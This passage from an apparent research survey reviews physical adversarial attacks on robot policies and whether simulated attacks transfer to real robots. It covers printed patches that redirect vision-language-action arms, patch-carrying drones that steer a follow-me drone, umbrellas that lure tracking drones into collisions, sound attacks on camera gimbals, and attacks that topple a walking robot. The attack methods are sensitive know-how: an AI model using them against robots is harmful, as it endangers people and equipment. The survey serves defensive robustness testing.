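The two columns differ in the version of OpenVLA used as well as in the images. The simulated patches came from a version trained on LIBERO tasks, and most of the older attack's 38% comes from three closely related models. The attack caused failures in 92% to 100% of runs on those three models but in no more than 25% on any other. The real images were used with a general version of OpenVLA that had no closely related models in the test, so part of the older attack's drop is due to the change of model.

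When made from real images, the arm-like patch caused failures in 93% to 100% of runs for six of the 12 models, but in only 11% to 26% for the four versions of CronusVLA. Fu and colleagues report no runs on a robot, so it is not known whether the patch would still resemble an arm once printed.

### Whether smoothing protects a real arm

*When Robots Obey the Patch* attributes weaker attacks on real arms to messier images and two mechanical causes, trajectory smoothing and redundancy. In a simulator, the model's output drives the arm almost directly.

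The differences in the images can explain the gap in the paper's table, but the mechanical reasons can't, because both patches acted on simulated arms. On the real robot, where smoothing could have helped, every attacked run failed. It is plausible that smoothing helps robot arms in general, but this study provides no evidence that it does.

How much smoothing should help depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. Suppose a policy sends 25 commands, and an attack adds a 1 cm error to each. The hand ends up about 5 cm off if the errors point in random directions, and 25 cm off if they all point the same way.

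Averaging the last five commands barely changes either figure, as with the car's steering. It should therefore do little to weaken textures like those on the Fetch's objects, which pull the gripper steadily in one direction.

Smoothing should work better against brief errors that cause immediate damage. One wrong command to open the gripper can make the robot drop a cup. If the software averages that command with four commands to stay closed, the gripper may not open at all. Smoothing also turns a sudden sideways jerk into a slower push, which is less likely to knock something over and gives the policy time to correct the motion.

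Redundancy usually means that an arm has more joints than the task requires, so it can reach the same hand position in several ways. The extra joints help the arm get around an obstacle or a joint limit, but not when the policy outputs the wrong hand position.

Testers can check the smoothing explanation by adding the real robot's smoothing to the simulator and rerunning the attack. If the simulated failure rate falls towards the physical one, smoothing explains part of the gap. If the rate doesn't change, they can look at the images instead.

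### Making an arm pick up the wrong object

An attacker may want the robot to do a particular wrong thing, which is harder than making it fail. Ye and colleagues (October 2026) tried this with the SO-101, the low-cost arm that Hickok used. The user told the arm to pick up a toy bee, and a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch instead.

The team compared two patches. They made the first with an older method that uses recorded images. They made the second by repeatedly running the policy with the current patch and correcting the patch for the situations the robot reached.

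| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No patch, told to pick up the bee | Picked up the bee in 15 of 15 runs |
| No patch, told to pick up the watch | Picked up the watch in 14 of 15 runs |
| Older patch, told to pick up the bee | Picked up the watch in 4 of 15 runs |
| New patch, told to pick up the bee | Picked up the watch in 8 of 15 runs |

The difference between the two patches could be due to chance. If they were equally effective, a gap at least this large would appear in about 26% of such experiments (Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 53% and 27%, an experiment would need about 49 runs per patch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

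The clean runs support the firmer conclusion that the new patch almost certainly had an effect. When told to pick up the bee, the arm took the watch eight times with the new patch and never without a patch, a difference that chance would produce only about 0.2% of the time. The older patch redirected the arm four times, which is weaker evidence because chance would produce that difference about 10% of the time. The team didn't test a random patch on the real arm, but in its simulated tests random patches redirected the robot in fewer than 2% of runs.

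This experiment measures the real arm's vulnerability, not transfer from simulation, because the study describes no simulated version of the bee-and-watch task. In simulated tests on other tasks, the new method redirected GR00T, the same type of policy, in 51% of runs on the layouts used to make the patches. The similarity between that figure and the 53% on the real arm is not evidence of good transfer, because the two come from different tasks and different patches.

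The simulated tests suggest that the new method's true advantage is smaller than it looked on the real arm. In simulation, the method raised the patches' average success rate across five models from 47% to 54%, though it lowered the rate for one model. Confirming a seven-point advantage on the real arm would take about 800 runs per patch.

Ye and colleagues also give an example of how tests on recorded images can mislead. In one scene, when tested on recorded images, three perturbations produced actions closer to those the attacker wanted than the new method's perturbation did. All three failed once the robot moved, while the new method's succeeded. The attacked robot reached positions that weren't in the recordings, where the attacker's desired action was different.

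Huang and colleagues redirect models that write an intermediate plan, such as a list of steps or the location of the target object, before choosing an action. To test how much the plan matters, they gave the models an instruction for one task and a plan for another. GraspVLA carried out the planned task in 94% of runs and the instructed one in none. MolmoAct completed the planned task in 13% of runs and the instructed one in 16%. A patch that changes the plan could therefore control GraspVLA almost completely, but MolmoAct follows its plan less closely.

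They printed their patches on paper for a real set-up, after calibrating for the camera's colours and the patch's position on the table. This is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker with access to the room could achieve, but a poor test of whether a pattern made only in a simulator would work, because the calibration supplies information about the real scene that a simulator lacks.

Whether such an attack works can also depend on the wording of the instruction. In simulation, Ye and colleagues improved Huang and colleagues' patches against a planning model called InstructVLA and redirected it in 73% of runs. When they reworded the user's instruction without changing its meaning, the rate fell to 20%. An extra sentence about the scene cut it to 16%. A physical test that repeats one instruction, as the simulated search did, may therefore greatly overstate the danger from a patch in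 a home or warehouse, where people phrase the same request in many ways.

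## Drones and legged robots

Few of the attacks tested on real drones were developed in a full simulator. Most teams instead developed their patterns by pasting them into recorded images, which provide a real background but usually no model of how the drone will respond. The attack in the main test on a walking robot was developed in a simulator, but it changed numbers such as the robot's estimated tilt, not images.

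### Patches carried by a second drone

PULP-Frontnet is a small neural network that lets the Crazyflie, a tiny research drone, follow a person. From a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels, it estimates the person's position relative to the drone and the direction the person is facing. The drone then moves to keep the person in the centre of its view. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) attacked the network with a second drone that carried two printed patches, one on each side. If a patch makes the network estimate that the person is to the left, the attacked drone flies left.

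The search used no simulator. The team took 6,144 real photographs, 4,028 of which came with the network and 2,116 from flights in their own lab. The program pasted patches into 90% of the photographs and kept the rest for testing. It minimised

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{m,k}(C)\,\big\lVert \bar p_k - g\big(\text{place}(C,P_m,T_{m,k})\big)\big\rVert .$$

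$C$ is a photograph from the training set $\mathcal S$, $P_m$ is one of $M$ patches, and $T_{m,k}$ is its position and size in the image. $g$ is the network's estimate of where the person is, and $\bar p_k$ is one of the $K$ false positions the attacker wants it to report. For each false position, the weight $w_{m,k}$ is largest for the patch that brings the estimate closest to it, so different patches can specialise in different positions. The program adjusted the patches' patterns and placements while adding random noise and perspective changes, a form of expectation over transformation. It never rotated a patch, because an ordinary drone can't hold a tilt and stay in place.

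During the attack, a second program decides where the attacking drone should fly:

1. For each patch and placement, it calculates where the victim would go if the network reported exactly the intended false position.
2. It picks the combination that would bring the victim closest to where the attacker wants it.
3. It calculates where the attacking drone has to hover for the patch to appear at the right place and size in the victim's camera, and which side has to face the victim.

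Some patches lost effectiveness because the Crazyflie runs a quantised network, which stores its weights as small integers to save memory. The team optimised patches on the full-precision network and tested them on the quantised one. With one search method, the average error was 0.192, compared with 0.048 for patches optimised directly on the quantised network. With two other methods, the difference was small. Testers should therefore optimise against the exact version of the network that the robot runs, or they may wrongly attribute a loss caused by quantisation to the camera.

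In the flights, the team used two patches and five false positions to try to make the victim drone follow a smooth path that swung up to half a metre to either side.

| Flight | Average distance from the attacker's intended path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no attacker | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacker, no person | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Attacker and person | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

These distances are weak evidence that the attacker controlled the victim. If the path swung evenly from side to side, a drone hovering in the middle would have been off by about 0.32 m on average, less than in any of the three flights. The 0.34 m figure also makes the attack look more accurate than it was, because the person drew the victim away in the second half of that flight and happened to lead it close to the intended path.

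The team tested patches of random noise on the photographs but not in the air, so the victim drone might have followed any printed square. The search minimised the distance between the network's estimates and the false positions. Recording the estimates during the flight would help to judge transfer, because that distance could then be compared with the distance on the photographs.

The researchers attribute the large errors to drag on the printed patch, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast. The search didn't account for drag, because a digitally pasted patch can jump from one placement to the next. In an earlier paper, *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), which used a single patch and no flights, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues expected the attacker to gain full control over the victim's motion, but the later flights gave it far less control.

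### Patches that distort a drone's sense of motion

*Visual odometry* estimates how a camera has moved by comparing consecutive images. A drone without GPS can add up these estimates to work out where it is, but small errors accumulate. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) optimised patches to maximise the accumulated position error of TartanVO, a published odometry network.

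In simulation, the patch resembled a giant advertisement on the side of a building. For the real data, the team flew a small DJI Tello drone indoors and recorded its video and true position. Software then drew the patches into the recorded frames at a spot marked by four printed markers. It also used the markers' black and white to estimate the darkest and brightest tones a print could have in that light. No drone flew past a printed adversarial patch, although Hanfeld and colleagues call these real-world experiments.

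The table gives the error in the estimated position as a share of the distance flown.

| Patch | Simulated flights, 10 m | Recorded real flights, 1.56 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 15% |
| A separate patch for each flight | 103% | 34% |
| One patch for all flights | 80% | 22% |
| One patch, tested on new flights | 61% | 19% |

On new flights, the patch raised the error by 137% in simulation and by 28% in the real frames. Patch size probably explains most of that gap, since the patch filled 22% of the simulated images and 9% of the real ones. When the team shrank the simulated patch to 10% and then 7.5% of the image, the increase in error fell to 84% and then 20%. At 9%, it would have been about 50%. The real flights were also much shorter, which gave the errors less time to build up. These results are therefore little evidence that simulation overstated the weakness.

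The team optimised separate patches for the simulated and real images, so the comparison covers only verdict transfer. Random patches and shuffled versions of the adversarial patch slightly reduced the error in both settings, so the increase in error under the adversarial patch came from the optimised arrangement of its colours.

The effect was much smaller when the odometry steered the drone. In ten simulated flights of 45 m, the patch raised the error from about 63% to 71% of the distance. Navigation was already so poor without the patch that there was little room for it to get worse. The team did not test this closed-loop setup on a real drone.

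In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori describe a patch whose content moves steadily in one direction, causing the software to misestimate the camera's motion. They tested it only in simulation.

### Umbrellas that pull a drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. Tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards when the box shrinks and backwards when it grows. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to make the box shrink onto a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flies towards the person holding it.

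If the drone starts at distance $d_0$ and the box shrinks to a fraction $r$ of the umbrella's width, the drone stops at

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person. With $\lambda = 1$, a box half as wide as the umbrella brings the drone from 12 m to 6 m. To bring it within half a metre, the box has to shrink to 4% of the umbrella's width. A pattern that always shrinks the box by the same fraction therefore leaves the drone hovering at a safe distance.

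The team dealt with this by simulating the drone's approach. They rendered a three-dimensional umbrella into recorded aerial video, zoomed in step by step, and optimised one pattern for all the steps. The result was a nested design that relies on its finer details at close range.

They first scored the patterns on video frames that the search had not used, counting how often the box shrank enough while the tracker's confidence stayed high. Then they printed the umbrellas and tested them with a drone they had built. For safety, a person carried the drone forwards until the box regained its original size. They tested each umbrella in seven runs, starting 6 to 12 m away.

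| Tracker and pattern | Score on video frames | Runs that ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, ordinary pattern | 42% | 0 of 7 |
| MixFormer, simulated approach | 79% | 7 of 7 |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, ordinary pattern | 44% | 0 of 7 |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, simulated approach | 51% | 7 of 7 |

For the second tracker, the score on video frames rose by seven percentage points, and the drone went from never colliding to colliding in every run. The score averages over frames and thresholds, whereas the drone's final distance depends on whether the box keeps shrinking.

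The paper also reports that every pattern pulled the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in 100% of runs. But if the starting distances were one metre apart, four of the seven were already within 9 m. A person also carried the drone, so these runs don't test the dynamics gap.

The team tested the adversarial umbrella in real flights with three commercial drones, making ten flights with each and having no access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 m and came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never hit the umbrella. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. Both follow from about 2 m. The team suspects that these lighter models lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro has.

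Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it had an ordinary pattern, not the nested kind that did best in the earlier tests. The pattern produced by the search looks like a standing person, so the drones may not have needed an optimised pattern at all. On video frames, the MixFormer pattern scored an average of 18% against trackers it was not made for. An ordinary photograph of the person being followed, printed on the umbrella, averaged 33% against the three SiamRPN trackers. The team doesn't report testing the commercial drones against such a photograph. If a photograph worked as well, the flights would show that the drones confuse pictures with people, a real weakness that an attacker could exploit without an adversarial search.

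### Sound instead of a pattern

The closest match between simulated and physical drone results comes from an attack that uses sound instead of a visual pattern. Drone cameras usually sit on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses motion sensors to hold the camera steady. Sound at the right frequency makes these sensors register motion that isn't there, and the gimbal turns the camera to compensate. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this to shift the view so that the tracker jumped from one person or car to another nearby.

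The simulated tests used the Gazebo simulator and PX4, flight software that real drones also run, with 108 trials for each combination of five trackers and two gimbals. The attack succeeded in 93.6% of trials; the tracker switched targets in 75.0% and lost its target in 18.6%. On a commercial drone, in bench tests and in flight, the success rate was 95.5%.

The simulated and real results agreed because the simulator used physical measurements for the part of the attack that was hardest to predict. The team had played sounds at the real gimbals, measured how fast each one turned and how much the response varied, and put those measurements into the simulator. Colour calibration likewise brings physical measurements into the simulation of a printed pattern.

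Both rates are also close to 100%, which could hide a moderate difference in the attack's strength. The simulated rates include failures that the sound did not cause. One tracker, SORT, switched or lost its target in 24% of simulated trials without an attack and in 94% to 96% of those with one.

### A walking robot that fell in simulation and in the lab

A controller for a four-legged robot takes in joint angles, estimated tilt and speed, and a command for where to walk. An attacker can change these numbers in software without rendering images, so the controller receives the same kind of input in simulation and on the real robot. Any remaining difference in outcome comes mainly from how the simulated and real robots move.

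*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* describes attacks on a walking controller for ANYmal, a robot weighing about 50 kg. The controller's developers had used it in DARPA's underground robotics competition. The attacker is itself a neural network, trained in simulation by trial and error. At every step, it reads the robot's state and chooses small changes to the inputs. It loses points while the robot stays up and gains points when the body tilts or shakes or the joints strain beyond their limits.

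For the test on the real robot, the attacker could alter two inputs:

- the commanded speed, by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and 0.5 radians per second of turning
- the estimated orientation of the body, by up to 3 degrees around each axis.

Neither could change by more than a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so going from zero to the maximum took at least 0.2 seconds. The team also penalised the attacking network for abrupt changes, because without the penalty its output flipped between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

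In simulation, the robot never fell when an attack only changed the commands, only changed the orientation, or only pushed the feet. It did fall when an attack combined any two of these, so testing one input at a time would have missed the controller's weakness.

The team then ran the same attack on the real robot, scaled down the orientation errors until the attack stopped working, and repeated the test after retraining the controller.

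| Controller | Largest orientation error | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 degrees | Stayed up | Stayed up |
| Original | 3 degrees | Fell | Fell |
| Retrained, new attacker | Up to 5 degrees | Stayed up | Stayed up |

To protect the hardware, they stopped the attack on the real robot just before it hit the ground.

### What the fall says about the dynamics gap

The original controller began to fail between 2 and 3 degrees both in simulation and on the robot, so the dynamics gap moved the limit by less than one degree. This result is encouraging but imprecise, since limits of 2.1 degrees on the robot and 2.9 in simulation would have given the same results. Testing in smaller steps would narrow the range. The study also doesn't report how many times the team ran each test, and only one condition in the table produced a fall, so the results can't support an estimate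 of precision or recall.

The attacker's design may have helped the attack transfer. The network computes each change from the robot's current state, so it can adjust if the real robot moves slightly differently from the simulated one. A fixed sequence of errors recorded in simulation would probably be more sensitive to such differences. Testing both attacks on the same robot would show how much more sensitive it is.

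The hardware test also included no pushes on the feet and, for safety, used only flat ground, so it left out the conditions in which motion is hardest to simulate accurately. In simulation, the attacker sometimes turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall. Whether that would work on a real staircase depends on friction and exactly how a foot lands.

Ordinary sensor errors can be as large as those in the attack without making this robot fall. The team measured orientation errors of almost 3 degrees while ANYmal walked normally indoors. The controller still rarely fails in practice, because natural errors don't coincide with harmful commands.

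Retraining provides indirect evidence that the simulated weakness was real. The researchers trained the controller further in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. The original controller quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, while the retrained one coped better with both. Retraining changed the controller's average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s.

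Later studies have mostly used such attacks for training. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses them to train a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. With a policy trained on random disturbances, the robot lost its balance 26 seconds into a dance, and training against a learned attacker reduced its errors. This is evidence that simulated attacks can make a policy more robust, but it doesn't measure how often a particular attack transfers to a real robot. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares several attacks on an ANYmal policy, but only in a simulator.

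The close match on ANYmal may not hold for other robots. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that a real Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot, drifted substantially forwards while walking sideways under a simulator-trained policy. This happened without an attack, so a tester who hadn't also run the robot without one could mistake such drift for an attack's effect.

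*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a program that tests drone software without using images. It searches in simulation for sequences of events that make the software behave wrongly, such as a change of flight mode at a bad moment. In field flights, four of six simulated failures recurred, a precision of 67% (95% interval 30% to 90%). The other two involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the simulator modelled it poorly.

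Simulation can also miss failures of this kind. *HIFuzz* (2023) mentions a fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never appeared in the simulator, and notes that faults in the timing of software events may occur only on real hardware. At that rate, a tester would have about a 21% chance of missing the fault in ten real take-offs, and would need 20 for a 95% chance of seeing it.
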